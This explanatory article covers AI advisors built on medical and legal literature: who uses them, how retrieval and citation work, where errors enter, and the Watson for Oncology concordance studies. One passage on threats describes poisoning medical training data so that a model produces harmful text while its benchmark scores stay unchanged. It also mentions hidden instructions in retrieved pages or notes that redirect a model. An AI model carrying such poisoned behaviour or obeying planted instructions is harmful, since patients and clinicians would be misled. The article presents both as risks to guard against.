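# AI advisors built on professional literature in medicine and law: how they work and how far they can be trusted

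## What these advisors are and who uses them

AI advisors for the professions are systems that draw on a field's literature to answer questions from its practitioners, who still make the decisions. In medicine the literature means journals, clinical guidelines and drug labels; in law it means statutes, regulations and case law. The practitioner types a question in ordinary language and within seconds gets a written answer, usually with citations. Such systems hardly existed before 2023. By 2026, most of the American doctors and lawyers who answered surveys were using some kind of AI at work.

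In March 2026, Navarra, Ikramuddin and colleagues typed a real patient's history into OpenEvidence, a service that is free to American clinicians (*Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*, 2026). The man was 75 and had worried about his memory for two years. He took several drugs and supplements and carried two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. His MRI scan showed scattered microhemorrhages (tiny old bleeds in the brain). The researchers asked, "What should be the next step in his diagnostic evaluation?" OpenEvidence recommended formal neuropsychological testing first, then blood tests for reversible causes and a review of his medicines. It singled out the antidepressant mirtazapine as a possible contributor and gave accuracy figures for a common screening test. After the researchers added his test results, it reached the same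 diagnosis as the treating physician, advised against the new anti-amyloid drugs because of the bleeds, and proposed the drug he had received. Its answers cited journals and guidelines.

Many questions are much shorter. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) published a lightly reworded sample of the questions physicians sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June. One physician asked at what size a pulmonary nodule becomes a pulmonary mass, and another asked how soon after childbirth to recheck long-term blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes.

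A lawyer's exchange looks much the same. For example, a lawyer whose client in California wants to sue over a broken written contract might ask a research tool how long the client has to file. A good answer would give the period (four years), cite section 337 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, and link to court decisions on when the period begins. The lawyer would then read those decisions to check whether they support the answer and whether a later court has overruled them.

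### What counts as an advisor

Nearly all of these products use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that its makers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer questions. A general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is an LLM sold for all uses. A specialized tool, such as OpenEvidence in medicine or Lexis+ AI in law, is a product for one profession that usually combines an LLM with a professional library. Such tools typically search the library first and then have the LLM write from the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

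The line between these specialized advisors and general-purpose models is blurry in practice. A general-purpose model with web search can also find and cite papers and cases, and a doctor who consults ChatGPT about a patient is using it as an advisor.

Who receives an advisor's answer matters as much as the software. An advisor answers a trained, licensed professional, who can reject the answer and is responsible for what follows. That check is missing when a system decides alone, for instance by issuing a prescription that no doctor has read, or when a chatbot answers a patient directly, since the patient often can't judge the answer. A dosing error that a cardiologist would spot at once could seriously hurt a patient who acted on it at home, so evidence from one of these settings doesn't transfer to the others. But professionals and the public sometimes use the same tools. Hicks (2026)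 points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people who represent themselves in court are turning to the same AI tools as lawyers, often because they can't get a lawyer.

OpenEvidence asks its users to register with professional credentials. Its terms of use, quoted in a review for medical librarians (Philip and Kurian, 2026, *OpenEvidence*), state that the service offers no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. This description is odd because the product will name a drug and a dose for a patient a doctor describes. The disclaimer is presumably meant to leave the decision and the liability with the doctor.

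### From hand-written rules to language models

The idea is about fifty years old. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an early expert system, which is a program that reasons from rules written by hand with the help of specialists. MYCIN questioned a doctor about a patient, used several hundred rules to infer the likely bacteria, and recommended antibiotics. It never went into routine clinical use. In the 1980s a group at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program that could work out whether a person was a citizen. These systems could list exactly which rules had led to a conclusion, something LLMs still can't reliably do. But people had to write and update every rule, and medicine and law change constantly.

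IBM took a different approach with Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large body of text for candidate answers and scoring them. IBM then sold hospitals a cancer advisor, Watson for Oncology, and a start-up called ROSS Intelligence used Watson technology for legal research, but neither product lasted. Most practitioners kept looking things up in commercial databases, such as UpToDate and DynaMed in medicine or Westlaw and Lexis in law. *Promise or Precaution*, an evaluation of OpenEvidence, describes the older medical references as curated summaries that readers have to navigate. The newer tools write a synthesis in response to a plain-language question.

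OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and professional products followed within months. OpenEvidence, Lexis+ AI and the legal assistant CoCounsel all launched in 2023. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, soon bought CoCounsel. The best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, came the same year. Hicks recounts that two lawyers gave a federal court in Manhattan a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge sanctioned them.

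As of 2026, the main specialized tools in medicine are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an AI version of the older UpToDate reference. OpenEvidence earns its money from advertising and has content partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA, among others. Pennic reported in December 2026, in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, that the company was offering hospitals a version that connects to any electronic health record, with no licence or integration fee. The makers of general-purpose models want the same customers. OpenAI began trying to attract physicians with a free ChatGPT in April, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*.

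Some doctors use both specialist and general-purpose AI tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general-purpose model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

The legal market is more crowded. It includes CoCounsel, Lexis+ AI, Harvey, Legora and Clio's Vincent AI, and law firms also use Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude heavily.

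### How many doctors use them

The most detailed count of users comes from an analysis of OpenEvidence's usage records from January 2024 to June 2026, led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital and published in JAMA in October 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 verified clinicians sent about 271 million questions in total. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company, according to iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

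Physicians asked about treatment and management in 33.1% of their questions and about diagnosis in only 13.9%. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field. The 88% was in emergency medicine, where a high share is less alarming because emergency doctors see patients from every field, but even 35% is a lot. Doctors within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers.

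The company's figures partly agree with this. OpenEvidence reported about 18 million consultations in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier, and by April 2026 it was reporting nearly 27 million. A rough interpolation between those months gives a figure close to the study's 271 million. The company's claims about the number of users are harder to reconcile with the study. In May company representatives said that roughly 650,000 physicians, nearly two-thirds of the US total, actively used the service, according to Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool. And one question it still can't* (2026). That is about 94,000 more than the researchers found over two and a half years. The two counts may use different definitions, but the lower one was produced with a published method.

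OpenEvidence accounted for 45% of physicians' reported AI use in a survey of more than 1,000 doctors (MedCity News, 2026). This figure is easy to misread as the share of doctors who use the service.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 about their use of AI in general. The summary of its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a widely quoted figure of over 80% of respondents using AI professionally. The detailed results are lower, with 72% having at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, and another 9% unsure what their practice offered. Much of this use is for paperwork. The use closest to consulting an advisor is getting summaries of research and standards of care, which 39% did, three times the share in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

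Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, reported that 74% of physicians use AI every day, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. That is higher than the share of the other sample that uses AI at all, probably because of who chose to answer.

Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who specialize in caring for hospital inpatients. Two-thirds had started using AI without institutional oversight, but most respondents used it in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters.

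### How many lawyers use them

The figures for lawyers come from surveys, some of them run by companies that sell products to lawyers. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) covers a report by 8am, which makes software for law practices. LexisNexis, which published *Scaling up*, sells Lexis+ AI. The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) polled its own member firms, and Ambrogi (2026) reports the results in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*. The legal press has also run or covered surveys, in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), and Mach's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026).

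| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8am, in LawSites | 1,300+ legal professionals, autumn 2025 | General-purpose AI for work | 69% |
| 8am, in LawSites | The same people | Legal-specific AI | 42% |
| Bloomberg Law | 700+ lawyers | AI at work | 83% |
| Law360 | Attorneys at law firms | AI at least once a week | 70% |
| Mach | Lawyers who graduated in 2022 | Regular use at work | Just over half |
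| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals | Adoption of generative AI | 94% |
| ILTA, in Ambrogi | 500+ law firms | Firm is "using or exploring" generative AI | 94% |

The highest and lowest figures in that range measure different things. A firm counts as "using or exploring" a product even if only one partner is trying it out. The most common product in ILTA's figures, at 76% of firms, was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is office software. CoCounsel and Claude were each at 44%, Harvey at 43% and Lexis+ AI at 26%. Harvey's share was 84% among firms with 700 or more lawyers and 22% among those with fewer than 50.

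8am's sample leans the other way, with more than 80% of respondents working alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. About a quarter were paralegals. Roughly a quarter of all respondents used AI as an advisor in the strict sense, since 42% had a legal-specific tool and 58% of those used it for legal research. By the same calculation, about 40% used a general-purpose model for general research. Doctors seem to have settled on one free specialized tool, while lawyers, at least in small firms, more often use a general-purpose model.

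### Three separate questions about trust

To judge if doctors and lawyers are right to rely on these systems, we need to know whether the advice is correct, whether users can tell when it is wrong, and whether patients or clients fare better. Heavy use alone doesn't show that their reliance is justified. People often mistake evidence on one of these three questions for evidence on another.

The memory patient's case gives some evidence of whether the advice is right, though one case can't establish an error rate. OpenEvidence's answers closely matched the care he had received, but an outside specialist in his condition reviewed them and found parts that were overstated, wrong or too shallow. The answers also hadn't specified the type of MRI scan that his doctors used to map the bleeds.

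Whether a user notices such flaws depends on the user and the kind of error. Hicks sorts legal mistakes by how they can be caught. A database lookup exposes a case that doesn't exist. Reading a real case carefully shows whether it supports the point, and a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case, shows whether a later court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch an argument that needlessly concedes something.

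Users who can check an advisor's answer don't always do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. iamedicale connects this bias to the JAMA figures, noting that doctors often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their own field, where they are least able to judge the answer. Citations help only partly. An editorial published with the JAMA paper warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the source was read correctly or that it applies to the patient.

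Accurate advice doesn't necessarily improve patient outcomes, because a doctor might have made the same decision without it, and doctors can also reject wrong advice before it does harm. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes. Rodman answered that nobody expects a reference work to do that. That is a fair point about a textbook, but it is less convincing for a service that recommends a treatment for a particular patient. In law, it is unclear even how to measure success, because a client can get excellent advice and still lose.

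## How an advisor turns literature into an answer, and where errors enter

An AI advisor can draw on professional literature in two ways. Its maker can train the model on the literature, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Or, with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software can add passages from a library to the prompt, the text the model responds to.

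During training, the model's weights are adjusted after each prediction to make the correct next piece of text slightly more likely. This doesn't store the papers for later reference. The model reproduces facts that appear in thousands of documents well, but is less accurate on rare ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of legal research tools, gives the example of asking for the year of a court decision. If the case is obscure, a model working from its weights alone may give a plausible but wrong year. The article compares answering from the weights alone to a closed-book exam, and retrieval to an open-book one.

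Most products like OpenEvidence mainly retrieve text from the medical literature, so the common description "trained on the medical literature" is misleading. It does fit some models. The editorial *Please stay seated* (Siau, 2025) mentions BioGPT, which was trained on 15 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. It also discusses GastroGPT, which drew on 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of gastroenterology texts. That is about as much text as ten ordinary books, far too little to train a fluent model from scratch, so an existing model presumably supplied most of GastroGPT's abilities.

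The distinction matters most when the literature changes. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* points out that a guideline kept outside the model can be replaced with a new version at once. Whoever maintains the collection can delete a retracted paper just as quickly, but nobody can reliably remove one from a model's weights. Even with retrieval, the model still writes the answer, and everything it absorbed in training can still influence what it writes.

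Two questions help show where errors enter. The legal one comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tested models on German statutes that had changed. On 10 February 2025, a tenant receives notice to leave, and ten days later objects by email. The landlord replies that an objection without a handwritten signature is invalid. This was the law until 1 January 2025, when section 574b of the German Civil Code began to require only "text form", which an email satisfies.

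The medical question, about the safest single dose of ibuprofen, comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 18 medical experts checked every stage of a typical RAG system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

### Splitting and searching the library

The software first cuts each document into chunks, often of a few hundred characters, because a whole textbook or civil code is too long to compare with a question. Cutting loses context, so a chunk from an ibuprofen study may give the dose but not who took it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Brazil's constitution, where one item reads "religious entities and temples of any cult". Those words have no legal effect without the opening of the article, which bars governments from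 taxing the bodies on the list.

Legal documents also resemble one another. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements and found that over 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. This is close to a worst case, since such agreements differ in little more than names and dates. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by adding a 150-character summary of the whole document to the start of each chunk. A plain summary worked better than one designed with legal experts.

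An embedding model then turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its makers trained it so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The question goes through the same model, and the software scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's vector. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The software keeps the highest-scoring chunks. It kept six in one of Prior and colleagues' systems and sixteen in Kim and colleagues' main test.

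A high score means that a chunk is about the same subject as the question, but the chunk may not contain the answer. The old and new versions of section 574b have nearly the same wording, so they score nearly the same for the tenant's question, and the vectors don't show which version was in force in February 2025. Prior and colleagues therefore had their software read the date in the question and discard every version not valid on that day. When they removed this filter, accuracy dropped substantially.

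In medicine, Kim and colleagues found that only 21.8% of the top sixteen passages retrieved for a question contained something an adequate answer needed. For 31% of the questions, none of the sixteen did. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller of the two models tested used them in its answer. Legal tools make similar errors. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that when Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther.

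Sometimes a search can't succeed until someone has done part of the professional's thinking. One question in the legal evaluation asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, though the real issue was negligence. To address this problem, Kim and colleagues had the model reason about the case first and use that reasoning to guide the search. This helped on average. But in one child with ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, the model first guessed parvovirus, so it searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for the right diagnosis. Such early mistakes are especially awkward because the resulting answer can still cite real sources.

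Many systems add a re-ranking step, in which a second model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. This can move down passages that merely share a topic with the question, but it can also add bias. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and others, who attached made-up publication dates to passages without changing the contents and found that LLM re-rankers moved the "newer" ones up. That preference would usually suit a doctor looking for current guidelines, but it can mislead a lawyer whose dispute depends on the law as it stood in 2012.

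### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The model now gets the question, the selected passages and some instructions, typically to answer from the passages and cite them. It can still misread a relevant passage. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this step without the search. They gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases the Court had overruled. Over 236 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%. GPT-5 got 82% right on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882, though there were only 17 decisions in the older group. Both models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

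Judicial opinions are easy to misread because they set out arguments at length before rejecting them. Westlaw's AI tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' ownership of the digital content they made in the game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced.

A second difficulty is that the retrieved passage may contradict what the model learned in training. In the tenant's case, the model learned "written form" from decades of German legal writing, but the retrieved statute requires "text form". The model has no firm rule for choosing between them. Prior and colleagues measured how strongly old law influences models by asking 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training. Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of them, but its reasoning was never fully correct. Many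 of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing accounts for much of the 40%. With date-filtered statutes in the prompt, the model got 83% of outcomes right and gave fully correct reasoning about half the time.

Retrieval helped less in medicine. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses that experts rated factual from 68% to 62%. It also lowered the newer GPT-5.4's accuracy on published case challenges from JAMA by five percentage points. Better searching and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of that loss, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than without retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the established medical knowledge in such tests, so an extra passage adds little and may distract them.

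These results are less contradictory than they look, because the German questions covered law that the models couldn't have learned, while most of the medical questions covered material they could have. Retrieval should therefore help a doctor most with a new drug or a revised guideline, and least with textbook medicine.

In the last step, the system attaches citations. Some systems have the model cite as it writes, and others look for support afterwards. Either method can produce a misgrounded citation, a real source that doesn't support the statement. In answer to the ibuprofen question, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose and cited a study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The study had used a 400 mg dose but had not examined whether it was safe. A doctor who followed the link would find a real paper on the same drug and dose. Overall, fewer than half of the retrieved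 passages that the two models cited were relevant to the question.

The legal evaluation found similar errors in two tools. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law while citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing any case at all. The researchers suspect that it writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, readers would have no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

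Invented references are now a small part of the problem, at least for models that can search. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study in which three recent models wrote 270 cardiology reviews using web search. The reviews contained 8,050 references, of which 11.5% to 29.6% were faulty, depending on the model. Only 0.6% of the faults were pure fabrications, while 77% were real PubMed numbers that belonged to a different article. Checking that the number exists would miss these errors, but opening the link would expose them. The error in the ibuprofen citation is harder to catch because the reader has to read the study and know what it set out to measure.

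Which step fails most often depends on the product. *Hallucination-Free?* counts an answer as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claim. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool tended to find useful material but misinterpret it. These figures describe the 2024 versions, and the researchers had to infer the causes from the list of retrieved documents each tool displayed.

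### How small error rates add up

An answer can easily contain a mistake even when each claim in it is very likely to be right. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 0.97 probability of being supported, the probability that all ten are supported is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so roughly one such answer in four has at least one unsupported claim. With twenty claims, the probability that all are supported drops to 0.54. The legal evaluation gives length as one reason for Westlaw's poor results, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

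Errors are rarely independent, though, because one bad passage can spoil several sentences. Imagine that one answer in ten rests on a bad passage, and that claims in those answers have only a 0.79 chance of support, while claims in all the others have a 0.99 chance. The average over all claims is still 0.97. But the share of clean answers rises to 82%:

0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The bad answers now contain about two errors each. When errors are independent, finding one false claim doesn't make the other nine more likely to be false, so the reader can correct it and carry on. In the clustered example, a reader who checks one claim at random and finds it false should raise their estimate of the chance that the whole answer rests on a bad passage from 10% to 70%, so it would be wiser to start again.

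Errors in Kim and colleagues' study may cluster somewhat in certain responses. Responses averaged about 20 statements, and 95% to 97% of the statements for which GPT-4o cited a retrieved passage were factual. If a response counts as factual only when every statement in it is, independent errors at those rates would leave 36% to 54% of responses factual. The experts judged 62% of responses to be factual.

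### Faults in the literature itself

Some of the literature an advisor draws on is unsound. Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, but the papers stay online and other articles go on citing them. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The researchers asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and say whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools search fixed databases that don't pick up new retractions.

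*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked 93 questions drawn from retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count may not reflect any ability to spot retractions. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question came from, and a model that doesn't connect a question with its source paper can't repeat that paper's findings.

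Most medical literature goes out of date without anyone retracting it. Vladika and others, cited by Prior and colleagues, found that eight leading models did much worse on medical questions where newer evidence had changed the accepted answer. The models often gave the older answer because older papers dominated their training data. Current guidelines can also conflict. For example, American cardiology societies diagnose high blood pressure from 130/80, and European ones from 140/90. An advisor that retrieves only one of these guidelines will give an accurate but incomplete answer.

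In law, a case stays in the database after a later court overrules it, and so do other cases that relied on it. One answer in the legal evaluation cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned. But the answer relied on that decision's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. The citator showed a positive signal for *Reynolds*, so a lawyer who looked up only that case would have found nothing wrong.

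Someone could also plant false text on purpose. Alber and colleagues tested this by replacing a tiny part of a model's training data with medical misinformation. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make the model more likely to produce harmful medical text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the damage. For tools that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that a more pressing threat is often hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note, which change the model's behaviour when the software retrieves the text. A tool that searches a closed, licensed library should be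 less exposed to this attack than one that searches the open web.

AI is also adding errors to the literature that future advisors will use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured how many cited titles matched nothing in the large scholarly indexes, and treated the rise above the pre-LLM level as invented references. They estimate at least 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. By August, invented references made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities. Review before publication caught few of them. Of the invented references in preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server, 85.3% remained in the published journal versions.

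A separate audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), far fewer than the roughly 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. The *Lancet* team verified references that had a DOI or PubMed number, and many invented ones presumably have neither. Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because guideline writers rely on reviews. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the affected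 papers.

For now, these references probably harm advisors less than misgrounded citations. An invented paper has no text, so a tool that searches full passages can't retrieve it. The harm is more indirect. Developers train models on the same open papers, and Google Scholar has begun to list some of the invented titles as separate entries, so looking up a title is less likely to reveal that it's fake.

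### Graded evidence and legal authority

Medical and legal libraries look much the same to the software, since both consist of long documents full of citations, but the reasons for trusting a statement differ between the two fields. A medical claim rests on evidence about groups of patients. A trial might show that a drug cuts the five-year risk of stroke from 5% to 4%, but it can't show whether a particular patient will be the one in a hundred who benefits. Guideline writers grade this evidence by quality, ranking randomized trials above observational studies and single case reports near the bottom. A good trial usually counts even if it was done in another country, and its findings tend to lose weight gradually as new studies appear.

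A legal claim rests on authority. According to de Martim, its correctness depends on which rule was in force on a given date, where that rule stands in the hierarchy, and which official act put it there. A hundred articles repeating the old rule about tenants' letters do not outweigh the amendment of January 2025. A ruling can bind every trial court in California and none in Texas. Even working out what the law said on a past date can take effort, because an amending statute usually gives only the new wording, and someone has to apply each change in order.

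Doctors should therefore expect many errors of degree. The advice may be right for the average patient but wrong for one with failing kidneys, or it may present a weak study as confidently as a strong one. Doctors should also expect answers to omit necessary information, such as a contraindication. In Kim and colleagues' test, the top sixteen passages together covered only 41% of the facts an adequate answer required.

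Lawyers should expect more answers than doctors do that rest on a real source that doesn't apply to their case, because it comes from the wrong court or the wrong year, or because a later decision reversed it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, such inapplicable authority contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. But part of the contrast between law and medicine comes from what the researchers counted. The legal study marked partly complete answers as correct, even if they left out an exception or a contrary case, so lawyers may face as many omissions as doctors do.

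Legal errors of this kind are often easier to confirm than medical ones once someone suspects them. The court, date and later history of a decision are on record, though finding them may take several steps. A doctor can check whether a trial exists and what it found, but often cannot look up whether its average result holds for a 75-year-old on six other drugs.

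## Agreement with experts and exam scores as measures of accuracy

Makers of AI advisors have mostly advertised how often their systems agree with experts and how they score on professional exams. Both figures are easy to produce because the answers already exist in hospital records of doctors' decisions and in exam answer keys. Researchers call the first figure concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches an expert panel's. IBM relied heavily on concordance to sell Watson for Oncology.

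### How IBM built Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM arranged for Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train Watson to recommend treatments. IBM began selling the product in Asia a few years later, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, and Watson returned a list of treatments in green ("recommended"), amber ("for consideration") and red ("not recommended"), with supporting articles.

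An earlier STAT investigation, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that Watson's advice came from Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, although IBM's marketing suggested that it came from the literature. The doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment should follow, and the software then searched the literature for articles to go with that recommendation. STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers work on Watson's bladder cancer advice. The group had to colour-code each treatment option for a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, though one oncologist remarked that there was little evidence to go on.

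Watson's recommendations and the articles it showed with them had separate origins, so the articles didn't always support the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had. Misgrounded citations like this one occurred years before clinics used LLMs.

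In July 2017 Watson had only 635 training cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and one or two doctors per cancer type had trained it. The cases were "synthetic", meaning that the doctors had made up the patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that IBM had started with real records in 2014 but switched because old records reflect old standards of care. That is a reasonable argument in a field where treatment changes every year. But Watson was still learning which treatments a handful of doctors preferred, without any data on which patients lived longer.

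Watson may have used little deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks from which LLMs later came. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) mentions machine learning and natural language processing in its description of the system, but not deep learning. The training cases served as the system's "ground truth", and the breast cancer module drew on 270 attributes of a patient, such as tumour characteristics and earlier treatments. A few hundred cases would be far too few to train a deep network on that many attributes from scratch. We can therefore learn little about today's LLMs from Watson's error rates. IBM's measures of Watson's success are more relevant, because vendors and researchers still use similar ones.

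### Agreement ranging from 20% to 98%

The best-known result came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together, and reported 93% agreement. Four of the eleven authors were current or retired IBM staff.

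The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson gave its advice in 2016. To allow for treatments that had become available in between, the board reviewed again the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without knowing which advice was Watson's. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a company post about an earlier presentation of the same study, reports that agreement rose from 73% to 90% after this review. On 638 cases, that means the board came to agree with Watson in about 108 of roughly 172 disputed cases. IBM took this as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science, and in many of those cases it may have. But the board didn't review the 466 or so cases where it had already agreed with Watson. Newer evidence might have changed its mind about some of those too, so a second review of this kind can raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

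The definition of agreement was also generous, since it included every case where the board's choice was among Watson's green or amber options. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, collected seven studies with full counts, covering 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was green in 55% of cases and amber in 29%. Watson advised against it in another 10% and didn't offer it in the remaining 6%. Agreement was therefore 84% if amber options are counted and 55% if they are not.

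In *Journal Review*, a critique of the Indian study, Coiera (2018) added that the study had left out some groups of breast cancer patients and that the hospital's own staff had read the records and entered the data in the form Watson needed. A less prepared hospital might have got a lower figure.

Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen found about 33% agreement with Watson and decided not to buy it, though the hospital had tried only 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 51%. Leif Jensen, who directs the centre that includes the hospital's oncology department, told STAT that Watson put too much weight on American studies. The Hospitalist reports that ten oncologists in China agreed with Watson about half the time on high-risk breast cancers. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, by Martin and colleagues (2023),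 reports that agreement in earlier research ranged from 20.2% for colon cancer patients aged 70 and over at a South Korean hospital to 98% for one type of metastatic breast cancer at Manipal. Part of that gap may come from how agreement was counted, because the Korean study seems to have included only the options Watson marked green.

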